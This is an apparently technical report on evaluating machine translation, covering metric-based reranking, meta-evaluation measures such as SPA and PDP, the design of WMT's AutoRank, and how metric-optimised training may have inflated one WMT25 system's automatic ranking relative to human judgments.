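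4. Test whether the difference is significant, using the same segments for both systems. This rules out luck in the choice of texts, but not a bias in the metric. The XCOMET gains that Kovacs and colleagues measured for MetricX-QE were significant at p < 0.001.

5. Have people who read both languages judge a sample without knowing which system produced which translation. They should rate accuracy separately from fluency, because optimisation can improve one at the expense of the other. A random sample gives the overall result. If the budget allows, it is worth adding segments on which the metric families disagree, and reporting those separately so that they don't distort the average.

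### The steps applied to reranking

Tan and colleagues followed most of this procedure in their 2025 experiments with up to 1,024 candidates. They used CometKiwi only to select translations, and evaluated the results with two string metrics and four learned metrics, all of which used a human reference. COMET and XCOMET are closely related to CometKiwi, so MetricX and the string metrics are more independent evidence. The table gives some of the English–Chinese results for Qwen2.5 models. The best possible MetricX score is 0.

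| Model size (parameters) | Candidates | BLEU | chrF++ | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1,024 | 31.7 | 27.4 | −2.58 | 77.7 |
| 7 billion | 1 | 35.2 | 29.7 | −3.10 | 73.6 |
| 7 billion | 1,024 | 35.4 | 30.5 | −2.31 | 79.1 |
| 72 billion | 1 | 40.6 | 34.0 | −2.53 | 77.3 |

Reranking improved the 7-billion model's score on every metric, though only slightly on BLEU. The reranked model scored better on MetricX and XCOMET than the largest model, the 72-billion, did with a single candidate, but it scored 5 points lower on BLEU.

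The human ratings, which cover English–Japanese, support a position in between. The reranked 7-billion model was rated slightly below the largest model with one candidate, and the reranked 3-billion model well below it, though both had scored higher than the largest model on XCOMET for the Chinese texts. Tan and colleagues conclude that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently beat larger ones with a single candidate. Their ratings support this for the 3-billion model against the 7- and 14-billion models, but not against the two largest. The sample is so small that differences of a point or two mean little.

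Tan and colleagues' choice of baseline probably made the improvement look larger. They drew every candidate at random, so their single-candidate baseline was a random draw. Kovacs and colleagues compared reranking with greedy decoding, which usually gives a better translation than a random draw. Part of the gain in the human ratings may therefore come from avoiding unlucky draws, which greedy decoding could have done without any metric. A team reporting a gain from reranking should include the system's normal output as a baseline.

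For English–Icelandic, all the learned metrics rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, including those that used a reference. Only the string metrics fell, and they did so for every model except the largest. In one example, the CometKiwi score of the selected translation rose from 0.30 with one candidate to 0.80 with 1,024, even though the translation chosen from 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese.

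## Choosing and combining metrics for an automatic ranking

Only human ratings can show how far a score is inflated, but an organiser usually has to pick the metrics for an automatic ranking before any ratings exist. The best guide is meta-evaluation, which tests how well each metric agreed with human judges on earlier translations. WMT runs a yearly shared task for this, in which metric developers score the translations from the general translation task and the organisers later compare those scores with the human ratings.

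### Measuring agreement with human judges

The simplest measure of how well a metric ranks systems is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and the human judges rank in the same order. It counts a near tie as much as a clear win. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which WMT adopted as its official system-level measure in 2024, gives partial credit instead. As in the test of MINTADJUST, the credit for each pair is 1 minus the difference between the human p-value and the metric's, both from one-sided tests. A p-value near 0 means that system A is clearly better than system B, a value near 1 means the reverse, and 0.5 means that neither appears better.

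If human judges put system A barely ahead of system B (p = 0.45) and a metric puts B barely ahead (p = 0.55), pairwise accuracy counts this as an error, but soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) gives a credit of 0.90. Conversely, a metric loses some credit under SPA if it puts a system only barely ahead when human judges clearly prefer that system.

SPA figures look better than they are, because a metric that found no difference between any two systems (p = 0.5 every time) would still score 0.5 on each pair the judges clearly separated and more on close pairs. If the judges clearly separated half the pairs, and their p-values for the other half were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this useless metric would average 0.625.

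For individual segments, WMT26 used pairwise difference Pearson (PDP), a measure that DiIanni and Deutsch, in *Don’t Sweat the Small Stuff*, introduced. For every two translations of the same source segment, a program computes the difference in human score, dₕ, and the difference in metric score, dₘ. It then pools the differences from all segments and correlates them. If it counts each pair in both orders, the differences average zero and the formula is

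PDP = the sum of (dₕ × dₘ) / √(the sum of dₕ² × the sum of dₘ²)

Large differences dominate these sums, so a metric can get a high PDP mainly by recognising bad translations. But an organiser also needs it to tell good translations apart.

### How a meta-evaluation can mislead

A metric can do well in a meta-evaluation without assessing translations at all. Researchers check for this with sentinel metrics, which are denied part of the input. For example, sentinel-src predicts translation quality from the source text alone, so it gives every translation of a text the same score. It is therefore useless for comparing translations, and a sound meta-evaluation should rank it last. It is well suited to finding difficult texts, and Kocmi and colleagues used an improved version to do this for WMT25.

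In this invented example, three systems translate an easy text and a hard one. The sentinel's scores correctly reflect the difficulty of each text but don't depend on the translations. The real metric ranks each text's translations correctly, but its scores don't correctly reflect the difficulty.

| Text and system | Human score | Sentinel | Real metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, A | 90 | 85 | 70 |
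| Easy, B | 85 | 85 | 66 |
| Easy, C | 80 | 85 | 60 |
| Hard, A | 60 | 55 | 72 |
| Hard, B | 55 | 55 | 66 |
| Hard, C | 50 | 55 | 62 |

Ordinary correlation over all six rows is 0.96 for the sentinel and 0.10 for the real metric. PDP reverses this order, giving the real metric 0.99 and the sentinel no credit, because all the sentinel's differences are zero. On WMT24 data, DiIanni and Deutsch found that PDP ranked sentinel metrics properly.

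Human judges often give two translations the same score, for example when neither contains an error. If a meta-evaluation counts every tie in a metric's scores as a mistake, a developer can break the ties by adding a tiny random number to each score and get about half of those pairs right by luck.

In 2023 WMT therefore began giving metrics credit for predicting ties. Its calibration procedure treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, chosen for each metric to give the highest accuracy. This makes poor metrics look closer to good ones than they are. If the judges scored 50 of 100 pairs as equal, a metric that gives every translation the same score gets 50 pairs right. A metric that never produces a tie but orders 40 of the other 50 pairs correctly gets only 40 before calibration. After calibration, no metric can fall below 50. Choosing the threshold on the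 test data also slightly favours metrics with finely graded scores over an LLM judge that scores in multiples of five, because finer scores give more thresholds to try. PDP needs no threshold because it treats a tie as a difference of zero.

The organiser of a meta-evaluation can guard against both problems by including a few useless metrics, such as a source-only predictor, a constant score and the length of the output. If any of them scores well, the measure used to compare the metrics is flawed.

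### What the WMT26 results show

*Hy-MT3* reproduces results from the official WMT26 findings, averaged over eight language pairs.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Systems (SPA) | Segments (PDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | Yes | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge (gemba-poly) | No | 0.884 | 0.510 |
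| COMET (2022) | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| XCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The best LLM judges were well ahead on both measures. The year before, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models were strong at ranking systems but did worse than reference-based baselines on segments.

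The choice of model matters a great deal, however. In Tencent's own table, the judge based on Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse than chrF on systems and much worse on segments, which contradicts the team's claim that all the LLM-based evaluators clearly outperformed conventional metrics. Tencent also tested its own judge, TransRubric, on the same data and reports 0.920 on systems and 0.744 on segments. TransRubric ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and its more elaborate prompt added little compared with the plain Gemini judge.

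Surprisingly, chrF ranked systems better than any of the learned metrics. CometKiwi's 0.724 is not far above what a metric with no information might get.

One hypothesis is that teams had optimised their systems towards learned metrics, which would make those metrics worse at telling the systems apart. The order of the results fits this hypothesis, because few teams now optimise towards chrF or spBLEU, while CometKiwi is a common choice for reranking. But the order alone doesn't establish the cause, and there are several other explanations.

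The languages probably account for some of it. According to WMT (2026), the eight priority pairs included translation from English into Northern Sámi, Icelandic and Estonian. The average gives each pair equal weight, so if CometKiwi had scored 0.40 on one pair, its average on the other seven would have been 0.77. BERTScore is not trained on human ratings and is a less obvious target for optimisation, but it ranked systems about as well as the 2022 version of COMET, which runs on the same underlying language model. Part of their gap to chrF may therefore come from that model's weakness in less common languages.

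The test conditions had changed too. The WMT (2026) task description specifies segments of several sentences, whereas the data up to 2024 consisted of single sentences. The references were machine translations that people had corrected, or texts that a program had selected. CometKiwi could not benefit from them. The human scores came from a new protocol, contrastive ESA, in which a judge sees three translations at once. Garland and Berger (2026) pointed out beforehand in *Pterodactyl*, an entry in the metrics competition, that nobody could know how the new scores would differ from earlier ones. They therefore chose settings for detecting error-free translations that would work tolerably across a range of conditions, rather than those that did best on old data.

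The organisers could test the optimisation hypothesis with the questionnaires in which WMT26 teams described their models. They would recompute SPA for CometKiwi using only pairs of systems that had not used a learned metric. If CometKiwi's accuracy rose sharply while chrF's stayed the same, optimisation would be a likely cause.

Until someone does this, the results support using a strong LLM judge and keeping a string metric alongside it where references exist. They give less support for relying on chrF alone. It did well in one year on eight language pairs, but Kocmi and colleagues cite repeated findings that it correlates poorly with human judgement. References made by correcting machine translation may also favour systems that resemble the one the translators started from.

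### The five metrics in AutoRank

Kocmi and colleagues chose AutoRank's five metrics from three families, hoping that the strengths of one family would offset the weaknesses of another.

Two of the five metrics were GEMBA-ESA judges, one running on GPT-4.1 and the other on Command A. Because their prompt names the target language, they should not give a high score to a fluent translation into the wrong one. The organisers also intended them to reduce the bias towards systems that use reranking. Command A officially supports only 23 languages, and OpenAI has not published a list of supported languages for GPT-4.1.

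MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and XCOMET-XL are reference-based metrics, whose scores usually agree better with human judgements when the references are good. The fifth metric, CometKiwi-XL, uses no reference, so a poor reference cannot distort its scores. The organisers left it out for language pairs without references, because MetricX and XCOMET can also run without a reference and serve the same purpose.

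Keeping the references secret gave some protection against optimisation, because entrants could only approximate their MetricX and XCOMET scores without them. CometKiwi and both GEMBA judges don't use references, so an entrant could run them on its own output before the deadline and get the same scores as the organisers. Where no references existed, an entrant who guessed the metrics could compute every component exactly.

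### From five scores to one rank

The metrics use different scales, so AutoRank has to make them comparable before averaging. For each language pair, the calculation has four steps:

1. Average each metric over all the segments, to give each system one score x per metric.
2. Rescale the scores on each metric:

   z = (x − median) / (maximum − Q₂₅)

   The median and the maximum are taken over all systems, and Q₂₅ is the 25th percentile, the score that a quarter of the systems fall below. (A tiny minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero.)
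3. Average the z values for each system, with equal weight for every metric.
4. Map the averages onto a scale from 1 for the best system to N for the worst:

   AutoRank = 1 + (N − 1) × (best average − system's average) / (best average − worst average)

The organisers divide by the distance from Q₂₅ to the maximum, instead of the full range, so that one very bad system does not push all the other scores close together.

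Suppose five systems receive these scores on two metrics:

| System | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | z on metric 1 | z on metric 2 | Average | AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.750 | −0.333 | 0.208 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.292 | 1.03 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.82 | 0.72 | −0.250 | 0.000 | −0.125 | 1.36 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.40 | −4.250 | −5.333 | −4.792 | 5.00 |

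On metric 1, the median is 0.84, and the distance from Q₂₅ to the maximum is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. A's z is therefore (0.90 − 0.84) / 0.08 = 0.75. A leads clearly on metric 1, but C wins overall because A is weak on metric 2. If A's lead came from optimising towards metric 1, combining the metrics has worked as intended.

The formula also limits what a system can gain from a single metric. When A raises its score on metric 1, it raises the maximum too, so its z can never exceed 1. Its average therefore stays below (1 − 0.333) / 2 = 0.333, C's average, and A cannot overtake C however far it inflates that score. With five metrics, no single one can add more than 0.2 to a system's average.

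There is no such limit on how much a system can lose, as E's scores show. A metric that wrongly scores a good system low can therefore hurt it more than one that wrongly scores it high can help it. The last step also partly undoes the second, because it stretches the scale to fit the worst system. Here E compresses the other four systems into the range from 1.00 to 1.36, so an AutoRank close to 1 doesn't necessarily mean a system was nearly as good as the winner.

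### When the metrics share an error

This protection depends on metric 2 being unaffected by A's optimisation. If the two metrics are related, A's score on metric 2 will also rise. The next table shows this case, with all the other scores unchanged.

| A's score on metric 2 | A's average | C's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.208 | 0.333 | C |
| 0.73 | 0.375 | 0.375 | A and C tie |
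| 0.78 | 0.708 | 0.167 | A |

A rise of 0.03 is enough for A to tie, while still only third on metric 2. At 0.78, A leads on both metrics and wins by a wide margin.

WMT25's English–Egyptian Arabic results provide a real example of this. Applying the formula to the scores that Kocmi and colleagues published for 37 systems gives the following z values for Shy-hunyuan-MT, which ranked first under AutoRank, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

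| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| GEMBA-ESA, GPT-4.1 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| GEMBA-ESA, Command A | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Published AutoRank | 1.0 | 5.6 |

Both LLM judges scored Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, but all three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, and by a larger margin. Giving the judges half of the total weight would not have changed the order, because they would have needed about 73%.

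Optimisation is one likely reason for the disagreement, since the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained it on a larger version of XCOMET. But they trained it on a GEMBA judge too, and the trained metrics may also have failed to reward Egyptian over Standard Arabic. For English–Czech, where dialect is not an issue, the two systems were closer. Shy-hunyuan-MT led on all three trained metrics, while GPT-4.1 put Gemini ahead by 2.1 points and Command A scored them almost equally.

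AutoRank weighted its five metrics equally, so trained metrics made up three fifths of the ranking score. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics often correlate highly with one another. The number of metrics is therefore a poor measure of how much independent evidence a ranking contains.

### When combining metrics helps

The simple model of metric error, in which a score is quality plus an error that varies equally, shows how much independence a combination needs. Suppose an organiser averages k metrics, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. If a team reranks with one of the metrics, and its chosen translations have an average error of e on that metric, their error on the combined score is

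e × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

If five metrics each have error variance e and the correlation between any two metrics' errors is ρ = 0.5, their average has error variance 0.6e. Adding more metrics with the same error variance and correlation cannot bring it below 0.5e. If the errors were uncorrelated, averaging five metrics would reduce it to 0.2e.

In the earlier example, one team reranked 100 candidates and gained 1.77 in quality, while a better team gained 2.5 without using a metric. The table gives the reranking team's results under different combinations. The better team scores 2.5 under every combination.

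| Organiser's score | Metric the team reranks with | Gain in score | True gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric | That metric | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Five metrics, ρ = 0.5 | One of the five | 2.84 | 1.77 |
| Five metrics, ρ = 0 | One of the five | 2.13 | 1.77 |
| Five metrics, ρ = 0.5 | The average of all five | 3.17 | 1.98 |
| Five metrics, ρ = 0 | The average of all five | 2.75 | 2.29 |

The better team ranks first only if the organiser combines five unrelated metrics and the other team reranks with just one of them. With five metrics, the ranking is correct if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.26. Organisers should therefore choose metrics from different families, with different training data and inputs. A string metric, a learned metric and an LLM judge are likely to offer more protection than five learned metrics.

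In the last two rows, entrants can reproduce the whole combination, and the better team loses even when the metrics' errors are unrelated. This is because the weaker team selects translations that all five metrics happen to overrate. Its translations do improve more than they would if it selected them with a single metric, so a good combined score is still a better target.

The organisers included GEMBA-ESA in AutoRank to reduce the bias towards reranking, then noted that some participants had used it directly as a reward in training. LLM judges used to be too slow and expensive for this, but their cost has fallen. Garland and Berger scored the official WMT26 test data with GPT-5.4 using 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. They limited token use by sending up to 20 segments at a time and not asking the model to explain its scores. A team with the budget to score every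 competitor's output could also pay to score several candidate translations of its own.

Changing the judge from year to year helps only if the new judge makes different mistakes from the old one. In the WMT26 general translation task, Wu and colleagues chose their output with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and that year's most accurate official judge of systems used its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. If the organisers had ranked systems with that judge, the entry would probably have had an advantage. The team's judging prompt also included the organisers' instructions for each text, which brought the team's criteria closer to the official ones. Choosing output this way is a sensible way to improve translations, but it makes any similar judge less independent.

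Withholding the names of the metrics until after the deadline makes it harder for teams to target the exact combination, but the protection is limited because they can guess from previous years and few strong metrics exist. WMT (2026) also announced Gemini 3.6 Flash, COMET and chrF in advance as baselines for its metrics competition. Organisers get more protection by withholding something entrants cannot easily reproduce, such as new human references or a judge trained on unpublished ratings.

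Some newer metrics may add more independent evidence. *PEAR* describes a learned metric that takes the source text and two translations, and predicts which translation is better and by how much. Its scores overlapped less with those of other leading metrics, which makes it more useful in a combination. But *PEAR* also recommends the metric as a utility function for MBR decoding. If teams use it that way, it will be less useful as an independent check.

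Combining metrics does not always improve accuracy. Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues (2025) found in *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task* that an ensemble could help if its members were well chosen. In the WMT26 results, an ensemble called bytepop_pro10 had an SPA of 0.918, slightly below the 0.924 of Gemini 3.6 Flash alone. An organiser may still prefer an ensemble because a single judge is easier to target, but the ensemble may not agree better with people.

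### Judges that rank their own relatives

An LLM used as a judge may also be one of the systems being ranked, a conflict of interest that older metrics did not create. At WMT25, GPT-4.1 and Command A both served as judges and appeared in the rankings. The published scores for Egyptian Arabic and Czech show no obvious favouritism, though two language pairs are too few to rule out a smaller bias. The GPT-4.1 judge placed Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-4.1 for both languages, and the Command A judge placed Command A only eighth for Egyptian Arabic.

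A comparison in *Hy-MT3* may show a judge favouring a related system, but the evidence is mixed. TransRubric, the judge that Tencent used to rank its own models against others, averages the scores of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. It ranked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning switched on, first overall with an average of 94.1, two points ahead of the next system. A GEMBA judge running on an OpenAI model placed it fourth, although less than a point separated the top four. On the WMT26 texts alone, however, both judges had DeepSeek and Qwen models in the top two places, so the DeepSeek model may simply be good. Organisers can avoid this uncertainty by using judges whose developers have no system in the competition. Where that is impossible, they should recompute the ranking without the judge concerned and check whether systems from the same developer change position.

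When Tencent ran TransRubric ten times on the same 651 translations, the standard deviation of its scores averaged 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 across ten human annotators. This consistency does not prove that the scores are fair, because a judge that always favoured the same kind of wording would be just as consistent.

### Reporting more than the combined rank

Two systems can reach the same AutoRank in very different ways. For English–Czech, Laniqo and Command A both had an AutoRank of 8.6.

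| System | CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XL | MetricX | GEMBA, GPT-4.1 | GEMBA, Command A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| Command A | 0.609 | 0.524 | −7.6 | 82.5 | 78.2 |

Laniqo had the second-highest XCOMET score, but GPT-4.1 scored it 12.6 points below Command A. A gap like this could mean that the team optimised its system for learned metrics, or that LLM judges undervalue the system's style. In either case, averaging the scores hides the gap. An organiser can publish a separate ranking for each family of metrics alongside the combined one, and have people evaluate first the systems whose ranks differ most between families.

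Averaging across languages also hides differences. *XQ-MEval* tested nine metrics on translations with planted errors and found that they can score translations of the same quality differently depending on the language. In the WMT25 results, the XCOMET score of Shy-hunyuan-MT was 0.639 for Czech and 0.388 for Egyptian Arabic, while its CometKiwi score was 0.658 for both. AutoRank avoids part of this problem by rescaling the scores within each language pair. Averaging raw scores over 30 pairs could favour a system for doing well in the languages where a metric's scores vary most.

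## Automatic and human rankings compared at WMT25

One entry led almost every ranking, even though AutoRank combines several metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT (Shy for short), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, had an AutoRank of 1.0 in 30 of 31 rankings. (Serbian counts twice because it has two scripts.) The exception was English–Bhojpuri, where its AutoRank was 11.5.

Human judges assessed 16 of these language pairs. In the findings, Kocmi and colleagues report that, excluding the human reference, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 of them. The two exceptions were Chinese and Egyptian Arabic.

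The table covers eight language pairs. A rank range gives the places a system could hold if one ignores differences that aren't statistically significant. The human reference also takes up a place in the ranking. Korean has MQM scores, where 0 is best, and the other pairs have ESA scores.

| English into | AutoRank, Shy | AutoRank, Gemini | Human score, Shy | Human score, Gemini | Human rank, Shy | Human rank, Gemini |
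|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 | 2–4 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 | 2 |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 2.5 | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 | 2 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Italian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Korean | 1.0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.7 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2–4 | 6–11 |

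The size of Shy's automatic lead did not predict the human result well. For Icelandic, Gemini was only 0.8 behind Shy on AutoRank, but human judges scored Gemini 14.4 points higher than Shy. For Chinese, Gemini was 3.0 behind on AutoRank, and the judges also preferred Shy.

Shy still had the third-best average human rank of all the systems over the 16 pairs, at 5.6, behind Gemini (2.3) and GPT-4.1 (4.4).

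### A rank correlation for English–Japanese

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two places. The next table applies the formula to the 18 systems that human judges assessed for English–Japanese, excluding the human reference. Systems with equal scores share the average of their places.

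| System | Place by AutoRank | Place by human score | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| In2x | 2 | 12 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Wenyiil | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| KIKIS | 6 | 13.5 | 56.25 |
| Algharb | 7 | 2 | 25 |
| CommandA-WMT | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral-Medium | 10 | 3 | 49 |
| GemTrans | 11 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Claude 4 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
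| Yolu | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| ONLINE-B | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| UvA-MT | 15 | 9 | 36 |
| Systran | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| NTTSU | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Laniqo | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 354.5, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 354.5) / (18 × 323) = 1 − 2,127 / 5,814 = 0.63

The same calculation for English–Italian gives 0.83. Both figures probably understate how well AutoRank separates good systems from bad ones, because human judges did not evaluate most of the weakest systems.

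Shy accounts for only about a tenth of the disagreement for Japanese. In2x, which used MBR decoding, fell ten places, and KIKIS, which reranked its candidates with a language model, fell more than seven. But choosing output by a score evidently doesn't always lower a system's human ranking, since Algharb also used MBR decoding, with a reranker, and rose from seventh to second.

### Egyptian Arabic

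The largest gap was for English–Egyptian Arabic, where Shy had an AutoRank of 1.0 and a human score of 3.2, while GPT-4.1 had an AutoRank of 6.7 and a human score of 77.0. This case needs separate treatment because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Judges were instructed to give 0 to a translation in the wrong language, and the scores suggest that they also did so for the wrong variety of Arabic.

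| System | AutoRank | Human score | Literary | News | Social | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 | 80.4 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 66.8 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 60.6 | 88.4 | 0.9 | 84.3 | 80.8 |
| ONLINE-B | 6.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| AyaExpanse-8B | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 10.5 |

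Gemini's results are the clearest sign that scores depended mainly on which variety of Arabic a system used. It scored above 80 on three kinds of text but 0.9 on news. It could probably translate news but wrote it in Standard Arabic, as Arabic newspapers do. The judges also agreed more closely on this language pair than on any other with a published figure. Their scores on a shared set of texts had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.28 for Japanese, which would make sense if they were mainly judging which variety a text was in.

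Optimisation cannot be the main cause, because systems not known to have been tuned to these metrics did just as badly. ONLINE-B, a public translation service, had almost the same AutoRank as GPT-4.1 but a human score 75 points lower. The metrics did not detect the dialect. In the preliminary ranking, Kocmi and colleagues list CometKiwi scores of 0.658 for Shy and 0.534 for GPT-4.1. Even the GPT-4.1 judge, whose prompt named the target language, scored Shy only 9 points lower than GPT-4.1 (75.0 against 84.1).

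Optimisation may have made some entries worse at dialect, since a reward that doesn't measure dialect doesn't train a model to use it. CommandA-WMT, which its developers adapted from Command A for the competition, had a better AutoRank than the original (4.1 against 8.6) but a lower human score (34.6 against 74.0). Its training data could equally explain the lower human score, if most of the Arabic in it was Standard Arabic.

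Shy also came last with the human judges for Bhojpuri, scoring 1.7. A score that low suggests that it produced the wrong language there too, though the published results don't show whether it did. AutoRank, which relied on chrF++ for that pair, had at least placed Shy well below the leaders.

### How Tencent trained the system

The team describes its method in a system paper by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They started from Hunyuan-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on text in one and two languages. They then fine-tuned it on translations collected from larger models, giving more weight to those that automatic metrics scored highly. After that came reinforcement learning with GRPO and this reward:

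r = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek

The last term is a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3. According to the findings, the team used XCOMET-XXL and prompted DeepSeek with GEMBA, so four fifths of the reward came from metrics related to three of AutoRank's five components.

For each text, the system produced five candidate translations with different settings. A second model, which Zheng and colleagues trained with the same reward formula, then produced the final output by either picking one candidate or writing a new translation based on all five.

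None of this broke the rules, and the team disclosed the reward and its weights. Shy won the constrained category in all but six language pairs, and in those six it lost to systems with 12 or 14 billion parameters, about twice its size.

A closer look at English–Serbian supports the view that the quality was real. An experienced machine translation researcher annotated 40 documents again, with these results:

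| English–Serbian translation | Score | Words in passages marked as errors | Words in especially idiomatic passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.4 | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Human translation | 86.9 | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 85.8 | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.8 | 8.3% | 1.0% |

With one annotator and 40 documents, differences of a point or two mean little, but Shy was clearly in the leading group.

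### Evidence that optimisation inflated its score

Kocmi and colleagues offer Shy's training signal as a possible explanation. They add that other systems shifted in the same way, and that at least some of those had used metrics in training or reranking. Shy's scores fit this explanation, since its advantage over Gemini for Czech and Egyptian Arabic came from the trained metrics.

Further evidence comes from the test suites, small sets of specialised texts that other researchers added to the competition. One of them, RoCS-MT, contains Reddit posts with misspellings and slang, and its developers scored the translations with CometKiwi, a relative of XCOMET. Shy came first on RoCS-MT in all three language pairs for which the findings compare several suites. It did less well on suites that tested particular skills, placing second on Icelandic sports terms, sixth on Icelandic legal terms and joint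 fifth on difficult Russian grammar and phrasing. Laniqo, which also chose its output with metrics, was third on RoCS-MT for Russian but in the bottom group with human judges. Shy may be good at informal text, but CometKiwi's scores are doubtful evidence of this, because the suite's developers found that it sometimes rewarded systems for copying a stretched word such as "mooooorreeee" instead of translating it.

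*In the Blind* (2026) uses automatic metrics to score the translation that human judges liked best for each paragraph in seven WMT25 language pairs, 1,409 translations in all. Their XCOMET scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.58. Shy's average XCOMET score over the whole test set was above this range in five of the seven pairs, and reached 0.66 for Ukrainian. The scores were much closer on MetricX, which was not part of the reward: 3.6 to 7.5 for Shy and 4.0 to 8.3 for the preferred translations (lower is better). The comparison is rough, since the texts differ and the XCOMET models may too, but this is the pattern one would expect from training on XCOMET.

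*In the Blind* also found that, of three metrics, only MetricX tracked the human ranking of systems in these pairs. Optimisation by several teams could be why XCOMET did not, though XCOMET may also be worse at scoring whole paragraphs.

### Other possible causes

The gap between Shy and Gemini in the judges' scores varied widely by type of text, which inflation alone doesn't explain well. For Icelandic, Gemini scored 28.5 points higher on fiction but only 1.8 points higher on news. For Estonian, the gap was 19.6 points on social media posts and 1.0 on fiction. A small model may handle some languages and styles less well than a large one, and produce fluent mistakes that the metrics miss.

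Context may also have played a part. Gemini translated 95% of its documents in one go, and the judges saw several paragraphs of a document together, so they could notice when a name or a form of address changed halfway through. The metrics scored each paragraph separately, so their scores could not reflect these inconsistencies between paragraphs.

For Maasai, Shy's first place depended on chrF++ alone, so no learned metric could have inflated it. The judges gave Shy 4.8 points and ranked it sixth. But the human translation scored only 9.6, so the results for this language pair are weak evidence for any conclusion.

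The human scores are also uncertain. They cover only half of the texts, and the judges agreed with one another much less for Japanese, where Shy fell furthest among the larger languages, than for Icelandic (0.28 against 0.69). The Icelandic result is therefore more reliable than the Japanese one.

Optimisation is probably the main reason a 7-billion-parameter model led nearly every automatic ranking. It explains less convincingly why human judges placed the system second in some languages and eighth in others.

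### A comparison that would separate the causes

The best test would be to have human judges rate three versions of Shy on the same texts, without knowing which is which: one from before reinforcement learning, one trained with a reward that excluded XCOMET and the DeepSeek judge, and one trained with the full reward. If the full reward improved AutoRank sharply but barely changed the human scores, the training inflated the automatic result. If all three versions trailed Gemini by a similar amount in Icelandic, the underlying model was weaker in that language. Both explanations could be true. Zheng and colleagues mention ablation studies, which remove one component at a time, but report results only for the finished system.

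WMT25 included a rough version of this experiment, because judges assessed both Command A and CommandA-WMT. The developers of CommandA-WMT trained it on preferences between translations, had it reason step by step, and used MBR decoding, mainly with a version of MetricX, to choose among 20 candidates.

| Language pair | AutoRank, Command A | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
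|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
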